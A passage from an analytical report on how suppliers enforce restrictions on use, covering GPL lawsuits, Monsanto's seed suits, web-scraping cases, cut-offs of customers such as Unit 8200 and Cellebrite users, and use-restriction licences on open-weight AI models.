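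These details come from the plaintiff, but they are still useful because "released the source code" can describe anything from a working package to files that nobody can use. A supplier that checked only whether Vizio had published something would have recorded compliance years ago.

The Conservancy is asking the court to make Vizio hand over the code, not for money. It argues that the GPL is a contract between Vizio and the programmers, meant to benefit anyone who buys the device, so a buyer can enforce it. Vizio replied that only a copyright owner can enforce the GPL. According to Software Freedom Conservancy's *Current Status of Vizio Case*, a federal judge sent the case back to a California state court in 2022 because the claim contained an "extra element" beyond copyright. In December 2023, the state judge refused to end the case in Vizio's favour.

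The later rulings were mixed. In December 2025, FOSS Force (2025) reported a tentative decision that Vizio owed the Conservancy the source code. Later that month the same judge, Sandy Leal, ruled that version 2 of the GPL doesn't require a manufacturer to make sure a television keeps working after its owner installs modified software. The Conservancy, which still wants the installation scripts, replied in *Judge in Vizio Case Rules on Issue Irrelevant to Rights Under Copyleft* (2025) that it had never asked for that. The law firm Baker Botts reads the ruling more broadly in its summary, *When Consumers Enforce Open Source*, as meaning that a company needn't permit reinstallation at all.

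In February 2026 Leal left the main dispute to a jury. The jury will have to consider whether buyers have rights under the GPL, and whether Vizio made a separate promise through a television menu that offered the source code on request. Baker Botts expects that the Conservancy would struggle to prove a financial loss but notes that the court could order Vizio to provide the code.

The trial has been delayed repeatedly. Days before its planned start in January 2026, the court took it off the calendar because an older case needed the time (Kühn, 2026, *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice*). PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial that could shake the smart TV ad* gave a new date of 10 August 2026, but the Software Freedom Conservancy's page on the case says "late 2026" and lists the case as ongoing. Eight years after its first letter, the Conservancy still hasn't got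 what it asked for. By early 2026 the court file had 710 entries and Vizio's lawyers had questioned Gingerich for ten hours, a burden few volunteer projects could sustain.

A win for the Conservancy would let every buyer of a device, not just a television, enforce the licence. The same reasoning might help with clauses against harmful use. A supplier struggles to sue over an injury to a stranger, but the stranger could sue if a court accepted that the licence was written for that person's benefit. No ruling in the Vizio case extends to such claims.

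The case has already given other manufacturers a reason to check their products. DLA Piper (2026) used it to warn clients that several open-source licences besides the GPL can require them to disclose source code, and Baker Botts advised companies to track the open-source software they use. Nobody has measured how many companies followed this advice.

### Patrick McHardy and suing for profit

Patrick McHardy had worked on the same part of Linux as Welte and once led its core team, but he sought money from companies. He would typically find a small breach, such as a missing copy of the licence, and ask the company to sign a promise to comply, with a contractual penalty for any further breach. Later he would point to another breach and claim the penalty. He approached dozens of companies, mostly in Germany. Because most settled privately, the total he collected is uncertain.

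McHardy raised both the chance and the size of a sanction, so companies that sold Linux devices in Germany had a stronger reason to comply. Other developers were appalled. They feared that companies would stop using Linux if a single contributor could repeatedly demand payment. The core team suspended him in 2016. In 2017, many leading Linux developers signed a statement that lets a company permanently keep its licence to their code if it fixes its first breach within 30 days of being notified. Red Hat, IBM, Google and Facebook soon made a similar commitment for their own code.

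In 2018 McHardy withdrew a case against the manufacturer Geniatech after appeal judges in Cologne expressed doubts about it. In 2022 he settled with his former colleagues, agreeing that further enforcement would need the support of a majority of the active core team.

The grace period helps companies that make honest mistakes, but it also lets a company ignore the licence until someone complains, then comply and lose almost nothing. The developers accepted weaker deterrence because they wanted companies to keep using and improving Linux. A supplier whose main aim was to prevent harm would probably choose differently, since publishing code late is much less serious than disclosing a patient's identity.

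### Monsanto and saved soybeans

Monsanto had far more money at stake and enforced its terms more strictly. In 1996 it introduced Roundup Ready soybeans, which survive its weedkiller Roundup. Harvested soybeans can be planted as seed, so a farmer who bought the beans once could in principle grow them for ever. Monsanto required buyers to sign an agreement that let them plant the seed for one season and sell the crop, but not save any of it to plant again.

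The Center for Food Safety, an American campaign group that opposes Monsanto's practices, reported in 2005 that the company had 75 employees and $10 million a year for investigating and suing farmers. Investigators followed up tips from neighbours, checked purchase records and took samples from fields. A breach was easy to establish once they had a sample, because a farmer whose plants carried the gene but who had bought too little seed to cover the land had probably replanted.

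By the end of 2012 the Center for Food Safety had counted 142 suits by Monsanto against 410 farmers and 56 small farm businesses. Monsanto counted 145 suits since 1997, of which 11 had gone to trial, and it won all 11. Private settlements were far more common. In 2006 the Center used Monsanto's documents to estimate that farmers had paid between about $85 million and $160 million to settle some 2,400 to 4,500 matters. Court records therefore omit most of the enforcement. Monsanto was selling seed to more than 325,000 American farmers a year, so the suits and settlements together involved a small minority of its customers.

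Homan McFarling of Mississippi, one of the farmers who fought, had signed the agreement and saved seed anyway. The agreement set damages at 120 times the technology fee, which was $6.50 a bag, and the trial court awarded Monsanto $780,000 on that basis. In 2004 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, threw out the award because the formula was an unlawful penalty. But Monsanto also had a patent, and a jury later set a royalty of $40 a bag for infringing it, about six times the fee. McFarling ended up owing $375,000.

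Patent law also applied to seed that farmers bought without signing an agreement. Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer, bought Roundup Ready seed for his main crop each year and obeyed the agreement that came with it. For a riskier crop late in the season, he bought cheaper beans from a grain elevator, a business that stores and resells farmers' harvests. Most of those beans came from Roundup Ready crops. Bowman planted them, sprayed the field with weedkiller, and saved seed from the plants that survived to use in later years.

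No contract covered the elevator's beans, and Bowman told Monsanto what he was doing. He argued that a patent owner's rights in an object end once somebody legally buys it. In Bowman v. Monsanto (2013), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him, holding that the buyer of a patented bean may eat or resell it but may not use it to make new copies. Bowman had to pay $84,456.

Bowman's conduct is better evidence about behaviour than the ruling is. He kept his signed promise not to save seed from his main crop, but replanted soybeans of the same kind that came without an agreement. He evidently took the contract seriously and thought he had found a legal way round it. He would probably have saved seed from his main crop too if the agreement had allowed it. This is a single case, but it is the closest these lawsuits come to comparing the same user with and without a contractual restriction.

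A patent doesn't guarantee a large penalty. Percy Schmeiser, a canola farmer in Saskatchewan who had no contract with Monsanto, saved and planted seed that he knew or should have known was resistant to Roundup. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled against him five to four in 2004, but he owed Monsanto nothing because the gene had not increased his profits.

Monsanto had no patent on the Roundup Ready gene in Argentina. The country's seed law let farmers replant their own harvest. It forbade them to sell saved seed without authorisation, but the authorities did little to stop the trade, and dealers sold large quantities in unmarked white bags. Monsanto stopped selling soybean seed there in early 2004 and blamed the black market. It then sued European importers of Argentine soy meal. That approach failed in 2010, when the European Union's highest court held that Monsanto's European patent didn't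 cover a gene that no longer performed its function in the meal.

American farmers, by contrast, rarely save soybean seed any more. According to the Center for Food Safety, saved seed made up 63 per cent of soybean seed in 1960 and 10 per cent in 2001. Much of this fall happened before 1996, as farmers switched to improved varieties, so Monsanto's restriction can't explain all of it. The contrast with Argentina suggests that the restriction and its enforcement considerably reduced the seed saving that remained. But the two countries differed both in what the law allowed and in how strictly it was enforced, so the comparison can't separate the effects of law and enforcement.

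### When a website's terms bind a scraper

Many websites' terms of service forbid visitors to collect pages automatically, and several companies have sued to enforce that ban. American courts have asked whether the scraper agreed to the terms, whether the terms covered what it did, and whether copyright law allows such a contract to be enforced.

hiQ Labs copied public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees were likely to leave their jobs. In 2017 LinkedIn sent a letter telling it to stop. hiQ sued instead, and a court ordered LinkedIn to let it continue while the case went on. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld that order for a second time. It considered that scraping pages open to everyone probably doesn't breach the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking.

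hiQ lost the contract claim, although people often cite the earlier decision as proof that scraping is legal. It had accepted LinkedIn's user agreement when it opened a company page and bought advertising, and its contractors had used fake accounts. In November 2022 Judge Edward Chen found that hiQ had breached the agreement. The following month hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000 and an order to stop scraping and destroy the data. By then it had largely gone out of business, so the order changed little.

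Meta was less successful against Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data and scraping tools. Bright Data had closed its Facebook and Instagram accounts. In January 2024 Chen, the same judge, ruled that Meta's terms governed people's use of the sites as account holders and didn't forbid scraping public pages while logged out. Meta dropped the rest of the case a few weeks later. A scraper could therefore avoid the contract by logging out and still have access to everything Facebook showed the public.

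X, formerly Twitter, had written broader terms, but Judge William Alsup dismissed its case against Bright Data in May 2024 on different grounds. X's users own the copyright in their posts, and X has only a licence to them. Alsup reasoned that X was using a contract to stop others copying those posts, and so was trying to set up a private copyright system that could override the owners' wishes and the exceptions Congress had made, such as fair use. Federal copyright law therefore displaced the contract claim, at least where it concerned copying and selling public data. Alsup was more receptive to claims about harm to X's servers, which copyright law doesn't address.

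The federal appeals court in New York had already reached a similar result in a case about song lyrics. Genius, a website where users transcribe lyrics, suspected that Google was displaying its transcriptions. Genius alternated straight and curly apostrophes to spell "red handed" in Morse code, and the pattern appeared in Google's results. But Genius didn't own the lyrics, and in 2022 the court held that copyright law displaced its contract claim. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

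Other courts have let contracts restrict copying, and most scraping decisions come from trial judges whose rulings don't bind other judges. A website's position is generally strongest when the scraper has an account and breaks a rule about using the service, and weakest when the website tries to stop a logged-out visitor from copying material that belongs to other people.

### Clearview AI and other scrapers told to stop

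Clearview AI's response to demand letters is clearer evidence of whether a scraper obeys terms it certainly knows about. The company copied photographs of faces from social media so that police and other customers could identify people. After the *New York Times* exposed the practice in January 2020, Twitter, Google, Facebook, LinkedIn and the payment service Venmo sent letters demanding that it stop. Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, replied that the company had a constitutional right to collect public information.

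Clearview said it had about 3 billion images at the time of the letters. It claimed more than 10 billion in October 2021 and 30 billion in 2023. The company didn't publish a count for each website, so it may have stopped scraping some of them, but the letters didn't end its business. None of the five companies is known to have sued after sending its letter.

Laws that gave rights to the people in the photographs had more effect. Illinois lets residents sue companies that take their biometric data without consent. After the American Civil Liberties Union brought a case under that law, Clearview agreed in May 2022 to stop selling database access to most private businesses in the United States and to stop serving the Illinois police for five years. It kept its other police customers and its database. European regulators fined it tens of millions of euros, but Clearview had no office in the European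 Union. The Dutch regulator added a fine of €30.5 million in 2024 and complained that earlier penalties hadn't changed the company's conduct.

Reddit has made similar accusations against AI companies. It sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic's bots had visited Reddit more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them. Anthropic disputed the claims. In October 2025 Reddit sued Perplexity, an AI search company, and three firms it accused of scraping Reddit posts from Google's results. According to Reddit, Perplexity cited Reddit posts forty times as often after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. Reddit also said that it had planted a post only Google's crawler could find, and that the post's contents appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours. These are one side's allegations, and citations might have risen anyway as Perplexity grew.

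Reddit's suit against Anthropic relied partly on its user agreement. Reddit's later suit relied mainly on a copyright statute that bans getting around technical barriers, so Reddit didn't need to show that any of the defendants had agreed to its terms.

Copyright owners have had more success against AI companies than websites that host other people's work have. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, for downloading pirated copies, and to destroy the files. The authors had no contract with Anthropic, but they didn't need one to sue for copyright infringement.

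### Why seed suits worked better than scraping suits

The three kinds of lawsuit differ in how easily the supplier can trace a breach, whether it can reach the defendant, and whether it has a property right as well as a contract.

| | GPL software | Roundup Ready seed | Web scraping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing a breach | Buy the device and examine its software | Test the plants and compare them with purchases | Server logs, if the scraper doesn't hide its identity |
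| Reaching the defendant | Usually easy, as it sells products in shops | Easy, as the farm can't move | Often hard, as the scraper may be abroad or anonymous |
| Property right | Copyright, sometimes split among many authors | Patent | Often none, as users own the posts |
| Typical result | Source code released, sometimes incomplete | Payment and an end to replanting | Mixed rulings, and scraping often continues |

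Monsanto had all three advantages and the money to use them. Its weaker record in Argentina, where it had no patent, shows how much depended on the patent, because the beans were just as easy to test there and the farms just as easy to find. Copyright gives the GPL similar force, which is why a volunteer like Welte could get results from much larger companies. Westinghouse also infringed a copyright, but the remedy was worth little because the company was collapsing.

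Scraping cases suggest that tracing a breach isn't enough by itself to enforce a restriction. Genius used a pattern of apostrophes in its lyrics to trace copies to Google, but still lost its lawsuit. Clearview's chief executive publicly defended its scraping, so nobody had to prove it had happened. However, the platforms lacked a clear right to the photographs, and the company thought the risk of continuing was worth taking.

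## Suppliers that cut off customers for prohibited uses

The platforms that wrote to Clearview had little to withhold from it, because it was copying pages anyone could open. A supplier has more leverage because the customer still wants its service or next delivery. In the following cases, the customers were a political consultancy, an intelligence agency, police forces and prisons, and the people at risk were not parties to the contracts.

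### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, ran a personality quiz on Facebook. About 270,000 people installed it. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data on users' friends, and it later estimated that the quiz had collected data on up to 87 million people. Facebook's terms allowed developers to use such data to run their apps, but not to sell it or pass it to data brokers. Kogan gave the data to Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that profiled voters for political campaigns.

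The Guardian exposed the transfer in December 2015, more than a year after it began. Facebook removed the quiz and demanded that everyone who held the data delete it and certify the deletion. Kogan's certificate arrived in June 2016 and one from Cambridge Analytica's parent company in April 2017. Facebook didn't inspect anyone's computers. Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee who later became the press's main source, said he only had to tick a box, sign the form and send it back. In March 2018 the New York Times reported that copies still existed and that its journalists had seen some of the raw data. Cambridge Analytica denied keeping any of it.

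Facebook had a stronger means of enforcement, banning Cambridge Analytica, but delayed using it. The firm began buying advertising on Facebook in late 2015, and Mark Zuckerberg later conceded that Facebook could have banned it then. Facebook suspended it only in March 2018, the day before the new reports appeared. Cambridge Analytica closed that May and blamed press coverage for driving away its clients, so publicity probably hurt it more than losing access to Facebook did.

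Facebook also began to review every app that had held large amounts of data before the company tightened its rules in 2014. Naked Security's *Facebook has booted tens of thousands of data-grabbing apps* reports that Facebook had suspended 200 apps by May 2018, 400 by August, and tens of thousands by September 2019.

The last figure is a poor measure of misuse. Archibong (2019), in *An Update on Our App Developer Investigation*, reports that all these apps came from about 400 developers. Many had never got past testing, and Facebook suspended many because the developer hadn't answered its questions. The company had confirmed no misuse beyond what it had already made public. It banned a few apps completely, including myPersonality, which had shared data with researchers and companies under weak protections and then refused an audit.

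Suspending an app could not recover data that its developer had already downloaded. Facebook's most useful measure was probably the 2014 change, which ended apps' general access to the data of users' friends, so later quizzes had far less data to pass on. Even so, Facebook's settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, requires developers to certify every year that they comply with Facebook's policies. The 2015 episode suggests that these certificates will do little unless Facebook checks some of them.

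### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's standard terms forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. After the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, met Microsoft's chief executive in late 2021, the unit began working with Microsoft engineers on a separate area of Azure, the company's cloud service. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit used this area to store recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The unit's own servers had held the calls of only tens of thousands of suspects. The article drew on leaked documents and 11 sources at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence. Some sources said officers had used the recordings to plan air strikes and find grounds for arrests, and several said the system had saved Israeli lives.

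Microsoft's first review missed this. In May 2025, after interviewing dozens of employees and reading documents, Microsoft (2025) announced it had found no evidence of a breach. On 6 August, +972 and the Guardian published articles on the same investigation, and Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling to look again. On 25 September the company's president told staff that it had disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's cloud storage and AI services (Smith (2025), *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

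Neither Microsoft nor the law firm opened the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. The second review used Microsoft's business records, which showed how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information the company couldn't access.

Privacy can't be the whole explanation, though, since Microsoft presumably already had most of those business records in May. It seems to have needed a specific allegation before it knew what to look for. It also expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, which gave it a reason not to look hard. One intelligence source told +972 that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary knew the files were audio, and that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Microsoft denies that it knew of any surveillance of civilians.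 The subsidiary's general manager and other senior staff later left, according to IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*.

The unit had moved its data before Microsoft acted. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a reprint of the Guardian's report, says the unit appears to have transferred as much as 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands within days of the August articles, which had alerted it at the same time as Microsoft. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put the recordings on Amazon's cloud.

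The cut-off was also narrow. The Israeli military had hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft wouldn't tell the Associated Press how it would stop the unit from using one of those instead. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products* quotes an Israeli security official as saying there would be "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the army, though an official would probably say that whether or not it was true. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) describes the loss as more serious, because Azure had also supplied tools for analysing the calls in real time and moving to another provider would take time.

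Microsoft closed the matter in June 2026 with its findings unchanged. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* addresses where the recordings went only by referring to press reports that the ministry "apparently planned" to use a competitor. The company has since given employees an anonymous way to report suspected misuse and is tightening its checks before it signs national security contracts. The anonymous channel may be more useful than the tighter checks, because some of the +972 sources worked at Microsoft.

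### Cellebrite in Serbia, Jordan and Kenya

Cellebrite, an Israeli company, sells police forces a tool called UFED that unlocks phones and copies their contents. The licence requires customers to use it lawfully. Amnesty International's *A Digital Prison* (2024) recounts how Serbian police took a journalist, Slaviša Milanov, to a station after a traffic stop in February 2024. He left his phone at reception, and when he got it back, the wi-fi and mobile data were off. He knew this could be a sign of hacking, so he asked Amnesty to examine the phone.

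Amnesty found that somebody had unlocked a phone with Cellebrite's tool and then installed spyware, which Amnesty attributed to Serbia's security agency, the BIA. It found similar traces on an environmental activist's phone. The BIA rejected the findings, and the interior ministry said it had used the tool lawfully.

Cellebrite (2024) promised to investigate when Amnesty published its report that December, ten months after the traffic stop. The promise apparently did not deter Serbian police. On 25 December, nine days later, they detained a student activist on the way to a ruling-party rally, and Amnesty later found that someone had used a Cellebrite exploit on the student's phone. Amnesty had evidence of at least two more cases, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Serbia*. On 25 February 2025, Cellebrite announced that it had stopped "the relevant customers" from using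 its products "at this time".

Cellebrite didn't name those customers. Two months later, Serbia's interior ministry bought more than 30 Cellebrite licences from a Belgrade reseller under a four-year contract signed in 2022. SHARE Foundation's *Abuses Fail to Dislodge Cellebrite from Serbia* reports that Radio Free Europe found the purchase in public procurement records. The February decision may have covered only certain police units or the BIA, or Cellebrite may already have relented. It may also have had little control over this customer from the start, because the police first received the tool as a gift from Norway's foreign ministry, delivered through a United Nations office.

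Later allegations led to no known cut-off. In January and February 2026 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that the authorities in Jordan and Kenya had used Cellebrite's tools on the phones of activists, including the Kenyan politician Boniface Mwangi. It had found traces of an application signed with Cellebrite's digital certificates and called them "high confidence" evidence. According to *Cellebrite cut off Serbia citing abuse of its phone unlocking tools* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026), Cellebrite's spokesman replied that "high confidence is not direct evidence" and that the Serbian case was not comparable, but didn't explain why.

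The Serbian evidence may have been stronger, because Amnesty could link the unlocking to spyware that appeared while police held the phone. But a police force that followed all three cases would learn that it can misuse the tool, be caught by experts and still keep it. Cellebrite also says it has stopped selling to more than 60 countries since 2020. If so, it may prevent more abuse by choosing its customers than by enforcing its terms against them, although it hasn't disclosed how many of those countries it dropped because of abuse.

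### Drug makers and executions

American states began using pentobarbital, a sedative, in executions because they could no longer get sodium thiopental. Hospira had stopped making sodium thiopental in the United States, and the states then bought it from a British wholesaler until Britain banned the export in 2010. BioEdge's *Danish company stops supplying Nembutal for US executions* counts 12 executions with pentobarbital between late 2010 and mid-2011. All of this was public, so Lundbeck, the Danish company that made pentobarbital, didn't need an investigator to find out how its drug was being used.

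The prisons had not broken a contract either, since Lundbeck had never sold to them directly. The company first sent letters to prisons in 11 states demanding that they stop. Officials were "unmoved by this rhetoric", according to Amnesty International USA's *European Drugs and U.S. Executions*.

In July 2011 Lundbeck changed how it sold the drug. A single distributor would ship it, and Lundbeck would review every order and refuse those from prisons in states that were carrying out executions. Hospitals had to sign a form promising not to use the drug for executions or resell it, and any that broke the promise would lose access to it, as Pharmaceutical Processing World reported. The people who signed had no interest in executions and needed the drug for patients with epilepsy, so they had little reason to risk losing access by breaking the promise.

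Other manufacturers adopted similar controls. Fresenius Kabi's *Pharmaceutical Products and Lethal Injection* states that the company does not sell certain drugs to prisons or allow others to. In autumn 2012 a distributor mistakenly sent Missouri's prison service some of the company's propofol, an anaesthetic, and asked for it back that November. Missouri returned it only in October 2013, after hospitals learned that the European Union might restrict exports of propofol if a state used it in an execution. In 2016 Pfizer closed the last open-market source of approved drugs used in executions.

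Supplies did run short. In October 2013 Ohio announced that it didn't have enough pentobarbital to execute Ronald Phillips, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A Drug Company Tried to Block the Use of Pentobarbital in Executions* reports. States carried out 46 executions in 2010, 43 in each of the next two years and 20 in 2016. The shortage explains an unknown part of that fall, because juries were also passing fewer death sentences and courts delayed many executions for other reasons.

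States looked for replacements almost immediately. Texas and several others turned to compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order and so don't depend on Lundbeck or Pfizer. Ohio executed Dennis McGuire with a new combination of drugs in January 2014, and he gasped for much of the roughly 25 minutes it took him to die. The drug makers' controls may therefore have made some executions crueller. Arizona tried to import thiopental in July 2015, but customs officers detained the shipment and the FDA, the federal drug regulator, refused to let it in.

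Many states also passed laws that keep the names of their suppliers secret. A manufacturer has to identify a wholesaler or pharmacy before it can cut it off, and these laws make that harder. South Carolina had executed nobody since 2011 and said that no company would sell it the drugs. It passed a secrecy law in May 2023, announced that September that it had obtained pentobarbital, and resumed executions a year later. Lawsuits over the electric chair and the firing squad had caused some of the delay, but the state found a seller within months of passing the law, which suggests that fear of exposure had been keeping sellers away.

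Some states now use execution methods that don't require drugs. Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen gas in January 2024, and South Carolina executed a prisoner by firing squad in March 2025. The United States carried out more than 40 executions in 2025, the most in over a decade.

### Detection by outsiders

| User | Who detected the use | How long it had run | What the supplier did | What the user did next |
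|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | Journalists | Over a year | Accepted deletion certificates, then suspended the firm in 2018 | Reportedly kept copies |
| Unit 8200 | Journalists, helped by insiders | About three years | Disabled some services after seven weeks | Moved the data within days |
| Serbian police and BIA | A victim and Amnesty | At least ten months | Cut off unnamed customers after ten weeks | The interior ministry bought licences from a reseller |
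| State prisons | No detection needed | About six months | Closed its distribution to prisons | Found other drugs, hid their suppliers or changed method |

No supplier discovered any of these uses through its own monitoring. The discoveries also depended on luck. If the spyware had left Milanov's wi-fi on, he might never have asked for help, and Cellebrite would have had no complaint to investigate. In the deterrence formula, the chance of detection was low, and for Cellebrite the chance of action after detection was well below one.

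However, these cases became famous because something had gone wrong. When a supplier notices a breach early and quietly closes the account, as AI companies say they often do, journalists have no scandal to report. The cases therefore exaggerate how often outsiders, rather than suppliers, detect breaches. They also leave out customers who read the terms and dropped a plan, and those who broke the terms and were never found out. Suppliers missed the breach in all four cases, but this can't be used to estimate how often they miss breaches in general.

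The cases show that a supplier's promise of privacy makes its ban on harmful use harder to enforce. Microsoft could have found the recordings by opening the files, but few companies or governments would store anything with a supplier that did so. Checking billing records is less intrusive, and in this case it was enough to support a decision once somebody knew what to look for.

### What delay and extra cost are worth

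Apart from Cambridge Analytica, which went out of business, none of these users is known to have given up the forbidden use because of a cut-off. But a user who has to switch loses time, and the substitute may be worse or dearer. Suppose that switching takes d months of a period of T months, and that the substitute then does the job s times as well as the original. The cut-off reduces the harmful activity by

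d/T + (1 − d/T) × (1 − s)

As an invented example, if a surveillance agency needs three months to move to a new cloud and the new system works 90 per cent as well as the old one, the supplier's cut-off reduces the agency's surveillance over three years by about 18 per cent. Slightly more than half of that reduction comes from the weaker system and the rest from the delay. If the new system works equally well, the reduction is only 8 per cent.

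For executions, the delay was long and mattered a great deal. Ohio didn't execute Phillips until July 2017, nearly four years after it ran short, though lawsuits and a reprieve to consider organ donation caused some of the delay. Costs also rose. Indiana's governor, Mike Braun, said in 2025 that a dose of pentobarbital cost about $300,000 and expired after 90 days, and he questioned whether the state should keep buying it.

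Unit 8200 probably lost much less. It had copied its data before the cut-off, and a source familiar with the project told +972 that buying its own servers would have been cheaper than using Azure. Losing Microsoft's AI tools may have hurt more, but nobody outside the unit knows how quickly it replaced them.

The difference lies partly in how many suppliers take the same position. A prison that lost Lundbeck's drug soon found that Fresenius Kabi and Pfizer wouldn't sell to it either, while Unit 8200 could reportedly turn to Amazon. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says Amazon didn't acknowledge its request to be open about its work for the Israeli military. Governments can also push back against a supplier that refuses them, as in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

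A supplier can have a lot of influence over a customer that needs its other products, as Ohio shows. The state has executed nobody since July 2018. Governor Mike DeWine has repeatedly postponed executions and said that if Ohio used a company's drugs to kill prisoners, the company might stop selling the state medicines for its patients.

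## Use restrictions on AI models that anyone can download

Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, called weights, and run them on their own machines. Many suppliers attach a list of forbidden uses to the download, but after downloading the weights, the user needs nothing more from the supplier, and the supplier can't see what the user asks the model to do. The supplier therefore can't cut off a user who breaks the restrictions, whereas Microsoft could close an account and Lundbeck could stop a delivery.

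### The main licence families

Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL, grew out of a 2018 proposal for sharing AI work while prohibiting harmful uses. The best-known version, OpenRAIL, lets people use a model commercially, modify it and pass it on. The research project BigScience wrote one for its language model BLOOM. The uses this licence bans include spreading verifiably false information and predicting whether somebody will commit a crime (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024, *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary*). Anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version of it, must include the same restrictions in their agreement with the next user.

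Meta wrote its own licence for Llama 2 in 2023 and has kept its general form since. Its acceptable use policy forbids harassment, practising medicine or law without a licence, and military use. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission. The flow-down clause requires less than OpenRAIL's, since a developer who passes Llama on must supply a copy of Meta's licence but needn't write a new agreement. Some terms protect Meta's business or its name. Llama 2's licence barred developers from using the model to improve rival language models. Meta dropped that ban in Llama 3.1 but required developers to begin the names of models built on it with "Llama", as Henderson and Lemley note.

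Google had similar terms for the first three generations of Gemma, its family of smaller open-weight models. The *Gemma Terms of Use* refers to a separate list of forbidden uses, the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which include infringing other people's rights and helping to bully or harass them. Users also must not "allow others to use" the model for those purposes. Anyone who shares Gemma must pass the restrictions on as an enforceable term and may add further terms only if they don't conflict with Google's. Google can also change the list later, so a use that was allowed at download may become forbidden, and users who don't check the list again won't know.

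Both OpenRAIL and the Gemma terms reserve the supplier's right to restrict a violator's use of the model remotely. The supplier probably has no way to do this once the model is stored on someone else's computer.

### How many models carry restrictions

Most models on Hugging Face have no restrictions on harmful use. In January 2024, McDuff and colleagues counted about 45,000 models under RAIL or Llama 2 licences, roughly a quarter of the 174,000 models whose licences they counted. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) covered 1.7 million models, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. It found behavioural-use clauses on 12.1 per cent and ordinary open-source licences on 61.5 per cent. These percentages appear to be shares of the models that had a licence.

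McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as growing. The number of restricted models did grow, to nearly 80,000, but their share seems to have fallen by about half. The size of the fall is uncertain because researchers classify licences differently. For example, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts 19 per cent of licensed models in a broader category of licences written for machine learning. All these figures count a model that nobody has downloaded the same as one with millions of users.

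Several well-known suppliers have changed their terms. The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences in the table are permissive, so they do not limit what people use the model for.

| Model family | Earlier terms | Later terms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma (Google) | Google's own terms, with forbidden uses | Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4, April 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Behavioural-use clauses on V2 and V3 | MIT for R1, January 2025 |
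| Stable Diffusion (Stability AI) | Behavioural-use clauses | An open-source licence, then behavioural-use clauses again |
| Llama (Meta) | Research only, early 2023 | Meta's own licence, with forbidden uses, from Llama 2 |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | MIT plus a duty on large companies to display the name | A licence of its own for K3.1 Pro, 2026 |

Alibaba's Qwen, Microsoft's Phi and IBM's Granite already had open-source licences without behavioural-use clauses when McDuff and colleagues did their 2025 study. A developer who dislikes one supplier's restrictions can therefore switch to another model more easily than a prison looking for pentobarbital could find a substitute.

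In *Gemma 4* (2026), Google said it made the change to give developers clarity, so that they could build without having "to navigate prescriptive terms of service". This suggests that the old terms put some developers off, although Google doesn't say how many. The restrictions no longer apply to copies people run themselves, but anyone who uses Gemma 4 through Google's servers must still follow a prohibited use policy, according to a reply to Dawid_M in *GEMMA API. Important question*, a thread on Google's developer forum.

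Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese open-weight model, has a licence written for it alone, which its Hugging Face page (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*) lists as "kimi-k3.1-pro". In October 2026, Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected it to become the strongest open-weight model in the world once Moonshot released the weights. A company lawyer who has often approved the MIT licence still has to read a licence like this one in full.

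As a technical precaution, Moonshot also cut hacking material from the training data before releasing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). A user who ignores the licence still gets everything the model can do, but has to teach it any skill it never learned. How much protection this gives depends on how difficult the teaching is.

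Smaller developers write restrictions too. McDuff and colleagues put a licence generator online in March 2024, with 10 compulsory and 15 optional clauses. Within 14 months people had used it to create 308 licences. Clauses against deception were among the most popular, and clauses about death or injury were among the least. Few of these developers could afford to enforce their restrictions. One researcher interviewed for the 2024 study said that licensing was "not our expertise" and would have taken resources the team didn't have.

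### Whether the terms travel with the model

Jewitt and colleagues tested whether licence terms carry over to software that uses models from Hugging Face. They took about 9,100 popular models, searched GitHub for Python programs that mention them, and analysed the code to confirm that each program loads the model. This left 136,375 software projects that used 6,999 models. They then compared each model's licence with the licences of the projects that used it.

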